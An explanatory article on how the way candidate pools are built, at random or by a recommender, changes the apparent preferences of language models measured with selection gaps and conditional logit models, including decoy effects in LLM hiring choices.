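# How the choice of candidates changes what a language model appears to prefer: random pools and recommender-filtered pools

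## What is measured when a language model picks from a list

To find out what a language model prefers, researchers usually show it a list of people, social media posts, products or job applicants and ask it to choose, repeating this hundreds or thousands of times with different lists. If the model picks some kinds of options more often than chance would produce, they report a preference. Economists and psychologists have long studied human shoppers and commuters the same way. The results matter because language models now rank posts, screen applicants and buy products on people's behalf. But the results can depend on how the researchers put the list together, particularly whether they drew it at random or let an algorithm narrow it down first.

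An example prompt in *Network Formation and Dynamics among Multi-LLMs* (Papachristou and Yuan, 2024) places the model in a school and gives it a student's profile, with a name ("Person 0"), a favorite subject (chemistry) and a list of current friends. The prompt then gives the same information for each candidate, including Person 1, who likes mathematics, and Person 33, who likes history. The model has to name at most one person to befriend and give a reason. In the experiments on real friendship networks from American colleges, the model saw fifteen candidates at a time.

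### Universe, pool and choice

The *universe* is every option the model could have been offered. One of the college networks, from Caltech, has 769 members, so the universe for a Caltech student is every other member who is not already a friend. The *candidate set*, or *pool*, is the set of options the model is shown in one decision. A pool of fifteen candidates is about 2 percent of the Caltech network, so some method has to select them.

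Candidate pools are commonly built in two ways. In a *uniform pool*, every eligible option had the same chance of appearing. A *filtered pool* comes from a *recommender*, an algorithm that scores options for a given user or query and passes on the highest-scoring ones. Friend suggestions, social media feeds and hiring portals all rely on recommenders.

A usable record of a choice includes the pool of candidates as well as the item picked. *Choosing to grow a graph* (Overgoor, Benson and Ugander, 2018) treats each new link in a social network as a choice and records both the chosen item and the set it was chosen from. Knowing that the model picked Person 33 reveals very little without knowing who else was on the list.

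Here, a model has a preference if, for a given prompt and kind of pool, it picks options with some feature more or less often than a random draw would. This definition leaves open whether the model wants anything. Papachristou and Yuan give the model no example choices to copy and describe this as a way to explore its "innate preferences," but picks alone are not enough evidence for so strong a phrase.

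Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had models shop on a mock website that displayed eight products in two rows of four. Although the positions were shuffled at random, GPT-4.1 strongly favored products in the first column. This is a preference in the statistical sense, and sellers would be right to care about it, but it is not a good reason to think that GPT-4.1 cares which column a product is in.

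### The selection gap

The simpler of the two usual measures is the *selection gap*, which is a group's share of the chosen options minus its share of the pool. If chemistry students make up 20 percent of the candidates and 30 percent of the picks, their selection gap is +10 percentage points. A gap of zero means the model picks the group about as often as a random draw from the same pool would.

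Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization by Default*, used this measure on posts from Twitter/X. They showed a model 100 randomly drawn posts, asked for the top ten, and repeated this 100 times for each combination of model and prompt. Left-leaning authors made up 17.9 percent of the pool. Their average gap, over three models and six prompts, was +9.0 points, which puts them at roughly 27 percent of the picks. Right-leaning authors made up 43.4 percent of the pool and had a gap of −4.2 points. (The leanings are themselves estimates. Two other language models inferred them, partly from profile bios, and could not place more than a third of the authors.)

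The models in this study received only the text of each post, with no information about its author. The gap in their picks is real, but it must come from something in the text that correlates with the author's politics, such as topic or tone.

This is a general weakness of the selection gap, which measures one attribute at a time even though attributes tend to be correlated. Chemistry students probably know many of the same people, for example, so a gap in their favor could come from the shared subject, the shared friends, or both. Separating the two effects requires a model of the choice that includes both attributes.

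### The preference coefficient

The standard tool for this is the *conditional logit*, a statistical model in which each option has a weight, and its chance of being the pick is its weight divided by the sum of the weights in the pool:

P(j | pool) = exp(b·x_j) / (sum over every option k in the pool of exp(b·x_k))

Here x_j is the list of option j's features, such as whether the candidate shares the student's favorite subject and how many friends the two have in common. The list b contains one number per feature, the *preference coefficient*, which measures how strongly that feature raises or lowers an option's weight. The score b·x_j is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its coefficient. The exponential function then turns the score into a weight that is always positive.

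For example, suppose a shared subject has a coefficient of 1.0, each mutual friend has a coefficient of 0.4, and the pool has three candidates.

| Candidate | Same subject | Mutual friends | Score | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes (1) | 0 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 46% |
| Ben | no (0) | 2 | 0.8 | 2.23 | 37% |
| Carla | no (0) | 0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 17% |

The unrounded weights add up to 5.94, and dividing each weight by that sum gives the last column. Ana is the most likely pick, but over many such decisions the model would pick someone else more than half the time.

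If Ben is taken off the list, the weights of Ana and Carla stay the same and sum to 3.72, so Ana's probability rises to 73 percent and Carla's to 27 percent. The odds between them are still 2.72 to 1. The conditional logit assumes *independence from irrelevant alternatives*, which means that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is in the pool. Real choosers can violate this assumption. A *context effect* is a real change in how the language model chooses between two options when the rest of the pool changes.

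The selection gap can change with the pool even when both coefficients stay the same. Students who share the subject make up one third of the first pool and 46 percent of the expected picks, a gap of about 12 points. Without Ben, they make up half of the pool and 73 percent of the expected picks, a gap of 23 points.

*AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026), a study of shopping with AI, traces the formula to research on human decisions by Luce in 1959 and McFadden in 1974. One way to derive it is to assume that a chooser adds a random amount to each option's score and picks the option with the highest total. If the random amounts are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side), the probability of choosing option j is exactly the expression above. Economists call the score a "utility" and the chooser "rational." The formula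 usefully summarizes how often a language model picks each option, whether or not anything inside the model resembles a utility.

Researchers observe the picks and estimate the coefficients from them. They find the values of b that make the recorded picks most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. One pick carries little information, so they need many. Allouah and colleagues generated 500 random scenarios for each of eight product categories, varying position, price, ratings, number of reviews and promotional tags, then fitted a conditional logit to each model's purchases.

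For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficient on the top row of the page was 1.224. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top, with everything else unchanged, therefore multiplies its weight by 3.4, the exponential of 1.224. If all eight products were identical, the top row would get 77 percent of the purchases. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the coefficient was 0.344, giving a factor of 1.4 and a top-row share of 59 percent. A coefficient of zero would mean that the row made no difference, and a negative one that the top row was a disadvantage.

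Coefficients also depend on the units of the feature. The coefficient per ten mutual friends is ten times the coefficient per mutual friend, though both describe the same behavior, so comparing the sizes of two coefficients makes sense only after checking their scales. Researchers often enter counts as logarithms, which makes the coefficient an exponent on the count. If the coefficient on the logarithm of a candidate's number of friends is 1, doubling that number doubles the candidate's weight, and if it is 0.5, doubling the number multiplies the weight by about 1.4.

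Three tendencies come up again and again in research on who connects with whom:

- *Homophily* is a tendency to choose those who share one's attributes. The opposite is *heterophily*.
- *Preferential attachment* is a tendency to choose those who already have many connections.
- *Triadic closure* is a tendency to choose those with whom one has connections in common.

Papachristou and Yuan give each tendency its own coefficient, with one for similarity, one for the candidate's number of connections, and one for the number of shared connections. A positive coefficient on similarity indicates homophily and a negative one heterophily. To compare two sets of fitted coefficients as a whole, they use the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of choice probabilities. It ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (disjoint). The distance between the choice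 probabilities for the three-person pool above and those for a blind draw, which gives each candidate one third, is 0.17.

Overgoor and colleagues point out another way to model triadic closure: leave the coefficients unchanged and restrict the pool to friends of friends, from which the chooser picks at random. Every new link still closes a triangle. Someone who saw only the resulting network might conclude that the chooser strongly prefers friends of friends, even though the pool contained nobody else.

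### Why a deployed model rarely sees a random sample

Most large recommendation systems work in a similar way. A recommender retrieves a short list from the universe, and a second system ranks the list or picks from it. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) already called this two-stage split "classic".

Recommenders separate retrieval from ranking because of scale. According to *360Brew* (2025), which covers the recommendation of posts, jobs and people, retrieval has to search an enormous number of items, so it uses simple, fast models and focuses on not losing good options. Ranking can then examine the few that are left more closely. Language models usually belong in this second stage because running them over a large candidate set takes too much computation (*Uncertainty Quantification and Decomposition for LLM-based Recommendation*, 2025). In the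 experiments of *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* (2026), for instance, the second stage receives 20 to 200 items from the full catalog.

*Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov, 2026) describes how VK, a social network with a friendship graph of 194 million users, suggests "people you may know." A first stage selects candidates using counts of user behavior, a learned retrieval model, and the Adamic–Adar index, which adds up the friends two people share and gives more credit for a shared friend who has few connections. The ranking model scores only these candidates. The Adamic–Adar index is zero for anyone without a mutual friend, so part of the first stage applies a form of triadic closure before the ranking model scores anyone.

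LinkedIn's feed applies a similar rule to posts. According to *Connected Content Retriever* (2026), a post is eligible only if one of the member's connections wrote it or interacted with it. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes hiring platforms that retrieve candidates for a recruiter and can automate much of the shortlisting. A chatbot that answers a shopping question may also be choosing from a filtered pool. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) argues that if the chatbot searches first, the brands it considers inherit the ranking of the search engine it uses.

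*Retrieval, Scoring, and Decoding Shape Performance and Stability in LLM-based Conversational Recommendation* (2026) includes a test that skips the first stage and puts an entire catalog of 6,924 movies into a single prompt. Doing the same with 194 million people seems impractical.

Researchers have good reasons to use either kind of pool. Papachristou and Yuan call uniform sampling a "neutral baseline," since every candidate has the same chance of being listed. Filtered pools are closer to what a deployed model encounters, but *Augment or Not?* (2025) notes that the retrieval stage may drop the right answer, and then even a perfect ranking model cannot find it.

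Anyone using such a study needs to know whether a finding from one kind of pool holds in the other. The nine-point gap in favor of left-leaning authors comes from random pools. A platform that lets a language model rank its feed would give the model posts that a recommender had already matched to one user's interests, and for some users nearly all of those posts might lean the same way. It is unclear whether the gap would persist there, or what it would mean if it did. The same problem arises when a finding from filtered pools is applied to unfiltered ones. An employer might test a model on shortlists, find that it picks men and women at equal rates, and then use it on all the applications, where the candidates differ far more than they did on the shortlists. If the result changes, the model may still be choosing by the same rule while only the measure changes, as the selection gap did when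 Ben left the list. Or there may be a context effect, meaning that the rule itself has changed.

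## How an unchanged preference can look different in another pool

A language model may be following the same rule in both kinds of pool even when it shows a strong preference in random pools and a weak one in recommender-filtered pools. The difference may come from the mix of options, the range of their features, correlations that the recommender creates, nonlinear effects, or the amount of noise in the choices.

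Most of the examples below use an invented model whose preference coefficients never change, so any change in the results must come from the pool or the analysis.

### The mix of options

Suppose a model picks one post from a pool of ten. If posts by group L have a preference coefficient of 0.5 and nothing else about a post matters, an L post has e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times the weight of a post from outside the group.

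| L posts among the ten | Share of the pool | Expected share of picks | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15.5% | +5.5 points |
| 5 | 50% | 62.2% | +12.2 points |
| 9 | 90% | 93.7% | +3.7 points |

L's share can rise by at most ten percentage points when L already makes up nine tenths of the pool. The rise is also small when L makes up one tenth, because the extra weight applies to only one post in ten. Researchers who moved from the evenly split pool to the one dominated by L would see the gap shrink by more than two thirds and might report that the preference had nearly vanished.

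The nine-point gap for left-leaning authors in the Twitter/X study by Pagan and colleagues could shrink in the same way. If the model's ten picks are treated as separate single picks, the gap roughly means that the model gave a left-leaning post about 1.7 times the weight of a post that did not lean left. In a feed where 90 percent of posts leaned left, the same weight would produce a gap of less than four points.

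One way around this is to compare odds instead of shares. In each row of the table, the odds that a pick comes from L are 1.65 times the odds that a random post from the pool does. This comparison is exact only if every pool has the same mix. If the researchers draw ten posts at random from an evenly split universe, some pools will contain three L posts and others seven. The average gap is then 11.1 points, and the odds ratio calculated from the averages is 1.57 instead of 1.65. A conditional logit avoids the problem by comparing each pick with the pool it came from.

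Ecologists face the same difficulty when they study which habitats animals prefer. *Relative Selection Strength* points out that an animal with a constant probability of selecting a habitat will use that habitat more when it encounters it more often. Ecologists often define selection as the ratio of use to availability, but *Effects of large‐scale disturbance on animal space use* warns that this ratio can change merely because availability has changed. If a fire destroys half the sagebrush in an area and the birds there still spend 30 percent of their time in sagebrush, the ratio doubles.

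Network researchers made a version of this mistake in older measurements of preferential attachment. They compared the popularity of the people chosen with the popularity of those available, but assumed that the mix of available people stayed constant as the network grew. In *Choosing to grow a graph*, Overgoor and colleagues simulated a network of 2,000 members in which newcomers chose others in proportion to their number of connections, so the true coefficient on the logarithm of that number was 1. One of the older methods wrongly showed that popularity had a weaker effect among the most popular members. A conditional logit, which used the options available at each step, estimated the coefficient at 0.987.

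They also simulated a larger network in which popularity did not affect the choice. Half the new links went to a random friend of a friend and the other half to a random member. People with many connections are friends of friends to more people, so they appeared on more of the restricted lists. When the researchers fitted a model that ignored those lists, it attributed about 45 percent of the links to preferential attachment.

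### The range of a feature

Researchers often divide each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of spread, before they estimate the coefficients. The resulting *standardized coefficient* is the change in an option's score when the feature rises by one standard deviation. Standardizing makes it easier to compare features with different units, such as years of experience and number of mutual friends, but it also makes the coefficient depend on how much the feature varies in the pool.

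Suppose a language model chooses among candidates using a similarity score with a coefficient of 2 per unit. In uniform pools, the standard deviation of the score is 0.5, so the standardized coefficient is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. A recommender that keeps only the more similar candidates cuts the standard deviation to 0.2 and the standardized coefficient to 0.4. The model's rule is unchanged, so a candidate who is one unit more similar still has 7.4 times the weight, but candidates that far apart now rarely appear on the same list.

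The figure of 0.4 fairly describes how far similarity separates the candidates who reach the model, but it is misleading when read as the strength of the rule and compared with the 1.0 from the other pool. Using raw units, or dividing by the same standard deviation in both analyses, avoids this problem. Papachristou and Yuan report coefficients on standardized scores, so anyone comparing them across pools should check which standard deviations were used.

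A narrow range also makes the estimate less precise. Each choice provides information about a coefficient roughly in proportion to the feature's variance, the square of its standard deviation. In the example, the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.04, so the researchers would need about six times as many choices for the same precision. With the same number of choices, a real preference may no longer be statistically significant, which is easy to mistake for indifference.

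If every option in the pool has the same value of a feature, we can't estimate the model's preference for that feature from its picks, however many we collect. The feature multiplies every weight by the same number, which cancels when each weight is divided by the sum of the weights, so any coefficient for the feature fits the picks equally well. For example, if a friend-suggestion system lists only friends of friends, we can't tell from the model's picks whether it prefers them to strangers.

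Filtering can also make a feature vary more, especially a rare one. Suppose 2 percent of the universe has a mutual friend with the chooser. About 74 percent of random pools of fifteen will contain no such candidate, so they provide no information about triadic closure. Across the universe, this yes/no feature has a standard deviation of 0.14. If a recommender raises the share to half, the standard deviation becomes 0.5, and the standardized coefficient rises from 0.28 to 1.0 even though the raw coefficient is still 2. The model would appear to prefer candidates with mutual friends much more strongly.

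### Correlation created by the filter

A recommender can also make two unrelated features look related. Suppose two yes/no features, x and y, are independent and each is present in half of the options. The model gives options with y three times the weight of options without it and ignores x. The recommender drops every option that has neither feature.

| Option has | Weight | Share of unfiltered pool | Share of picks | Share of filtered pool | Share of picks |
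|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | 25% | 12.5% | – | – |
| x only | 1 | 25% | 12.5% | 33.3% | 14.3% |
| y only | 3 | 25% | 37.5% | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| both | 3 | 25% | 37.5% | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| **x in total** | | **50%** | **50%** | **67%** | **57%** |

In the unfiltered pool, the model picks x-options exactly in proportion to their share of the options. In the filtered pool, they make up 67 percent of the options but only 57 percent of the picks, so the model seems to avoid them. The filter keeps options without x only if they have y, so all of those options have y, compared with only half of the options with x. The model's preference for y therefore looks like a dislike of x.

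Statisticians call this *Berkson's paradox*, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital data. Using a conditional logit does not automatically solve it. Fitting the model to the filtered choices with x alone gives a coefficient of −0.41 for x. Adding y gives the correct coefficients, 0 for x and 1.10 for y.

In a realistic hiring case, suppose x is a referral from a current employee, y is a high test score, and the portal's recommender shortlists every applicant who has at least one. A model that selects only on test scores will then seem to penalize referrals. If x were instead membership in a group that the recommender favors, the model could appear to discriminate against that group in an audit of the shortlists, even though it ignores membership.

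Most recommenders don't use such a simple either-or rule, but adding up several features and keeping the highest totals has a similar effect. A candidate who is weak on one feature needs to be strong on another to make the list. If two features are positively correlated in the universe, their correlation can be weaker on the list, or even negative.

Leaving out a relevant feature can be a serious problem in uniform pools too, because many features are correlated to begin with. Papachristou and Yuan fitted GPT-4's picks on three college networks several times, using different combinations of features. These are their coefficients on the logarithm of a candidate's number of connections:

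| Network | Number of connections only | Adding shared connections | Adding shared connections and similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 0.50 | −0.02 | 0.41 |
| Swarthmore | 0.33 | −0.18 | 0.18 |
| Chicago | 0.28 | −0.04 | 0.23 |

The picks are identical within each row, but at Swarthmore the apparent preference for popular candidates turns into an aversion and then back into a weaker preference. Popular candidates are more likely to share connections with the student, so the apparent preference for popularity in the first column partly reflects triadic closure. The rise in the last column is harder to explain. Among candidates with equally many shared connections, those with fewer connections overall may tend to be more similar to the student, which would make low popularity partly a proxy for similarity.

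Human choices show a similar pattern. When Overgoor and colleagues studied whom people chose to follow on the photo-sharing site Flickr, accounting for triadic closure greatly reduced the estimated effect of popularity. A recommender that changes the correlation between popularity and shared connections would also change the error that comes from leaving out triadic closure. An analysis that leaves it out could therefore give different answers in uniform and filtered pools.

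### Effects that do not follow a straight line

A coefficient on a raw count assumes that each additional unit has the same effect. But a tenth friend may matter much more than a 110th. If so, the estimated coefficient depends on the range of counts in the pool.

For example, suppose a candidate's score equals the natural logarithm of their number of friends. In a pool where candidates have between 5 and 15 friends, going from 5 to 15 adds 1.10 to the score, or 0.11 per friend. A recommender that favors popular people might instead produce a pool where candidates have between 100 and 200 friends. Going from 100 to 200 adds only 0.69, or 0.007 per friend. A straight-line analysis would therefore show an effect per friend in the second pool roughly one sixteenth as large as in the first. An analysis using the logarithm of the number of friends would give a coefficient of 1 in both pools.

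Even when popularity is measured on a log scale, its estimated slope can depend on the pool. On Flickr, Overgoor and colleagues gave each level of popularity its own coefficient and found that people preferred accounts with no followers to accounts with just a few, although they generally favored more popular accounts. If a language model behaved this way, a pool with many accounts with no followers could produce a flat or negative slope, and a recommender that removed those accounts could make the slope positive.

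The effect of one feature can also depend on another. In *Scaling choice models of relational social data*, Overgoor, Supaniratisai and Ugander (2020) analyzed public payments on Venmo. They estimated separate coefficients for recipients in the payer's neighborhood (past contacts and their contacts) and for everyone else. The coefficient on a recipient's popularity was negative inside the neighborhood and positive outside it.

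A chooser that behaves this way would appear to avoid popular people in pools of friends of friends and to favor them in pools of strangers. A single rule in which the effect of popularity depends on familiarity would explain both results just as well as the idea that the recommender had changed the chooser's preferences.

### Noise in the choices

A logit model can only measure a preference relative to how noisy the choices are. If the random amounts added to the options' scores double while the scores stay the same, every fitted coefficient halves.

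In the earlier friendship example, doubling the noise would lower the coefficient on a shared subject from 1.0 to 0.5 and the coefficient on each mutual friend from 0.4 to 0.2. Ana's chance of being picked would fall from 46 to 40 percent, and Carla's would rise from 17 to 24 percent. A shared subject would still be worth two and a half mutual friends, but the model's choices would reflect that preference less consistently.

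The noise includes everything that affects the pick but is missing from the analysis. Some of it comes from the model's random sampling of its output, which researchers control with a setting called *temperature*. The rest can come from the wording of a profile, a name, or a candidate's place in the list. If the researchers record only the subject and the number of friends, a recommender could raise the noise by selecting profiles with long and varied descriptions. The coefficients shrink only if the noise itself grows. Nearly equal scores alone don't shrink them, because the formula already predicts that close contests will be unpredictable.

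Papachristou and Yuan changed the temperature directly. For GPT-4 on the Caltech network, raising it from 0.5 to 1.5 lowered the coefficient on similarity from 1.95 to 1.72, on number of connections from 0.41 to 0.36, and on shared connections from 0.59 to 0.55. These are drops of 7 to 12 percent, and the ratios between the coefficients changed little. This is roughly what we would expect from a change in noise, although the coefficients for Swarthmore and Chicago moved less evenly.

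If temperature were the only source of noise, tripling it should have cut the coefficients to about a third, but the decline was small. Most of the noise in the logit model probably came from elsewhere, such as profile details that the three features do not capture. A recommender that changes how much those details vary could therefore affect the coefficients more than a large change in temperature does.

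### When the coefficients should agree

A conditional logit's coefficients in raw units are the same for any kind of pool, apart from sampling error, if three conditions hold. The logit must be correctly specified, with the right curves for the features and noise that follows the same distribution in every pool. The analysis must include all the relevant features. The filter must not use the noise in the model's choice when it decides which options to include in the pool.

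Let C be a pool that the model saw, and let b be the model's true coefficients. Since the filter did not use the noise, the noise in the surviving options has the same distribution as before filtering. The probability of each pick therefore still follows the conditional logit formula with coefficients b, however the options got into C.

Now let β be any set of coefficients that the researchers might try when they maximize the likelihood. If the model picked option j, the slope of the log-probability of that pick as β changes is

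x_j − (sum over every option k in C of P_β(k | C)·x_k)

where P_β is the probability that the formula gives when β takes the place of b. The first term is the features of the chosen option. The second is the average features the researchers should expect in the pick if β were correct. When β equals b, the expectation is right, so the difference averages out to zero over repeated choices from C.

This is true of each pool separately, so it is also true of any mixture of pools, random or filtered. The log-likelihood of a conditional logit has no local peaks below its maximum, and that maximum is unique as long as the options within the pools differ enough to separate the features. With enough recorded choices, the estimate therefore converges to b. In the example with the L posts, a coefficient of 0.5 predicts that they get 15.5, 62.2 and 93.7 percent of the picks in the three pools. Solving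 for the coefficient from any one of these percentages gives 0.5, even though the selection gaps are very different.

This result holds even if the researchers don't know how the recommender works, which is useful because companies rarely publish their ranking formulas. The researchers need only the list that the model saw and the relevant features of every option on it. But if they themselves discard some of the unchosen options before the analysis, most ways of doing so require a correction.

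The condition about noise is easy to violate by accident. In the example of x and y, researchers who have no record of y treat it as part of the noise. But the recommender used y to build the pool, so the noise is no longer independent of the filter, and the estimated coefficient on x is wrong. The same thing can happen when a language model produces the shortlist and then chooses from it. A candidate with weak recorded features who still made the shortlist probably has some unrecorded quality that the model favors. The recorded features may then seem to matter less in the final choice than they do.

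### When the filter depends on the chooser

The chooser's features are also relevant. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) examines what happens when people have different preferences and each person's pool depends on their own preferences.

In their example, a quarter of the population are cat people, who choose a dog a quarter of the time, and the rest are dog people, who choose a dog three quarters of the time. Nobody chooses a fish. Three quarters of the cat people see only a cat and a dog, and the others see a fish as well. The proportions are reversed for dog people. Dogs then account for 50 percent of the choices from the pool without the fish and 70 percent from the pool with it. The difference arises because dog people make up a larger share of those who see the fish, not because the fish makes dogs more attractive. If the whole population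 saw the same pool, dogs would get 62.5 percent with or without the fish.

Tomlinson and colleagues prove that this combination can produce any pattern of choice probabilities, even when every individual follows a logit model. It cannot distort the average in this way if the pools are independent of the chooser or all choosers have the same preferences.

A study that sends one fixed prompt to one language model, with no information about a user, meets the second of these conditions because the same chooser makes every choice. A study that asks the model to choose on behalf of many different users may meet neither, because the prompt describes each user's tastes and the recommender used those same tastes to select the options. Including the relevant user attributes in the analysis can solve this problem if they capture how preferences differ between users.

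Hotel bookings on the travel site Expedia show how filtering the candidates can distort a coefficient. According to Tomlinson and colleagues, many users saw hotels that already matched their preferences and booked the cheapest, so an ordinary analysis exaggerates the importance of price. Star ratings would matter more if people chose from hotels that the site had not matched to them. A language model that books hotels from personalized search results could likewise appear to give price more weight than it does.

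### Reading a difference between pools

If the coefficients differ between pools by more than sampling error, at least one of the conditions has failed. Overgoor and colleagues show this in a simulation of 80,000 choices. Three quarters were choices among friends and friends of friends, with a coefficient of 0.5 on the logarithm of popularity. The rest were choices among everyone else, with a coefficient of 1. When the researchers fitted a single logit to all the choices, the estimate changed with how many unchosen options they kept and how they sampled them. When they modeled the two kinds of choice separately, the estimates for the local choices were accurate and fairly stable. They recommend treating such instability as a "diagnostic signal" that the choice model is wrong.

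The signal does not show which part is wrong. The first thing to check is whether the comparison uses coefficients in the same raw units, because selection gaps and standardized coefficients can change even when nothing is wrong. The next explanations to check are missing features, the wrong curve, a change in noise and differences between choosers. The other options may also have changed the choice itself, as decoys and list order can, but that is a stronger claim and needs evidence that the simpler explanations cannot account for.

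Researchers have often used surveys of how San Francisco residents travel to work and to the shops to demonstrate context effects, because the relative appeal of two forms of transportation seemed to depend on which others were available. Tomlinson and colleagues confirmed that a model with context effects fitted the choices significantly better than a simple logit, but the improvement was no longer significant once they controlled for the travelers' characteristics. In the Expedia data, however, significant context effects remained after similar controls.

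## How the other options can change the choice itself

The conditional logit assumes that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on the rest of the pool. This assumption, called independence from irrelevant alternatives, often fails for people, and there is now good evidence that it can fail for language models too.

### Why near-duplicates break the assumption

The economist Gerard Debreu raised the standard counterexample in a 1960 review of Luce's work, according to *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026). Transport researchers know it as the red-bus/blue-bus problem. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. All three options have the same weight, so the logit gives each a third of the trips, and the car's share falls from 50 to 33 percent. A commuter who doesn't care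 about color would keep driving half the time and split the other half between the two buses. The odds of the car against the red bus would then rise from 1:1 to 2:1, but the logit keeps them at 1:1.

In 1972, the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed *elimination by aspects*, a theory that handles such cases better. In this theory, a chooser picks a feature, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. The chooser keeps or discards similar options together, so a new option takes most of its share from the options it resembles.

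Near-duplicates should be more common in filtered pools, because a recommender scores every option by the same formula and the top scorers tend to have the same strengths. Suppose a hiring portal shortlists nine backend developers with almost the same résumé and one equally good frontend developer. If all ten have the same weight, the logit predicts that the frontend developer will be picked 10 percent of the time. But a language model that first chooses between frontend and backend, and then chooses a person, might pick that developer 50 percent of the time. Researchers who fitted a logit to such shortlists would conclude that frontend experience multiplies an applicant's weight by nine. In pools with five developers of each kind, the same language model would show no preference.

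### A decoy applicant

*Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood et al., 2013) names three effects of adding an option as central to research on human choice. The *similarity effect* is the one in the bus example. In the *attraction effect*, adding a decoy that is clearly worse than one option but not the other makes people more likely to choose the first option. In the *compromise effect*, adding an extreme option makes people more likely to choose the option that now lies in the middle.

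The attraction effect is an especially serious problem for the logit, because in that model a new option can only take share from the others. This is also true of any model that gives each option a fixed score plus random noise, if the noise does not depend on the pool.

Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, tested whether a decoy applicant could change whom GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hire. Their prompt put the model in the role of a recruiter, named two qualifications and stated that both were equally important. For a nursing job, the applicants had these years of experience:

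| Applicant | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 | 6 |
| Competitor | 6 | 3 |
| Decoy | 2 | 5 |

In the control condition, the model chose between the target and the competitor. In the treatment condition, it also saw the decoy, who is worse than the target on both counts but has more patient care experience than the competitor. The researchers measured the target's share of the picks with the decoy present minus its share without. This is a strict test, since every pick for the decoy counts against the effect. They averaged over all six orders of the three applicants, reading GPT-3.5's probabilities directly and sampling 100 answers per order from GPT-4.

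With GPT-3.5, the decoy raised the target's share in all six occupations: full-stack developer, welder, mechanical engineer, social psychologist, house cleaner and nurse. With GPT-4, the increase was larger on average and statistically significant in every occupation except mechanical engineer. In that occupation, the target had a PhD and the decoy had a master's degree. The effect appeared when the decoy also had a PhD. The effect was most extreme for the nursing job when the decoy was listed first and the target last, with GPT-4 going from almost never choosing the target to almost always choosing it once the decoy was added.

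GPT-4 also showed strong signs of a compromise effect. It chose the target more often when the options included an applicant with one year of the first qualification and eight of the second, who made the target look balanced. A long warning that explained the decoy effect and how to avoid it did not significantly reduce the average bias of either model.

With GPT-3.5, the decoy helped the target only when the two had the same gender. The prompt conveyed gender only through "his" or "her." In two occupations, a male decoy lowered the share of choices that went to a woman who was better qualified than he was. An audit that compared how often the model picks men and women could therefore find a gap that depends on which weaker applicants were on the list.

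Valkanova and Yordanov suggest that decoys could get into real pools through duplicate records, such as an outdated résumé listed beside the current one. Applicants could also exploit the effect by submitting a second, slightly worse résumé under another name. A recommender would often keep such a decoy, because a résumé only slightly worse than a strong one still gets a high score. A random draw from thousands of applicants would rarely include both résumés.

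The effect of decoys on longer lists is less clear. *A phantom decoy shifts wild forager decisions in a natural environment*, a study of wallabies, cites recent research finding that decoy effects in people shrink as the number of options grows. But *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* found that UK wine buyers' bias toward a wine that was both better and cheaper than others grew with the share of the options it beat. One decoy among fifteen applicants may have little effect, but several could still influence the choice.

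### Whether newer models still show context effects

The hiring experiment used models that are now several generations old. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) had already tested decoys on language models choosing between products. Later tests give mixed results.

Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025) tested several GPT models in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* and found attraction, similarity and compromise effects in all of them. They also found *repulsion*, in which adding a decoy makes a model less likely to choose the option that beats the decoy.

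*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the bias-related errors that earlier studies found on classic cognitive tests. This makes it more plausible that a current model would ignore an obvious decoy. But when the target and the competitor are equally qualified, there is no right answer, so better reasoning may not settle the choice.

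Language models that judge other models' answers are also sensitive to the alternatives. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) had Llama 3 models rank three answers to a prompt, then rank them again with one answer replaced. The order of the other two reversed in 10.5 percent of cases for the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.1 percent for the 70-billion-parameter one. When the replaced answer came first on the list, the rates were 17.0 and 13.5 percent. If the models sometimes reverse the order even when the list is unchanged, some of these reversals are noise.

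The most careful test, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju's *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), separates the effect of other options from noise. The researchers studied Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance and called the model almost 300,000 times. The tasks were to classify customer requests and news stories, so each item had a right answer. The researchers tracked the odds of the right answer against the strongest wrong answer as they added a third option.

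Every kind of added option changed the odds by more than run-to-run variation could explain. On the two main datasets, the typical shift was a factor of 1.2 for an unrelated option and up to 1.7 for a paraphrase of the wrong answer. The paraphrase works like the blue bus:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Paraphrase of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding the paraphrase | 66% | 34% | – |
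| After, if the odds were fixed | 49% | 26% | 26% |
| After, if the paraphrase were a perfect substitute | 66% | 17% | 17% |
| After, as measured | 64% | 24% | 12% |

The right answer lost almost none of its share, so the logit's prediction is far off. But elimination by aspects predicts that the two versions of the wrong answer would split their share evenly, and they did not.

An option that resembled the wrong answer also drew choices away from it, raising the odds of the right answer by about 10 percent. This is a similarity effect, the opposite of an attraction effect. It does not show that decoy applicants no longer affect choices, because the decoy nurse is an inferior version of the target, while the added label is only similar to the wrong one.

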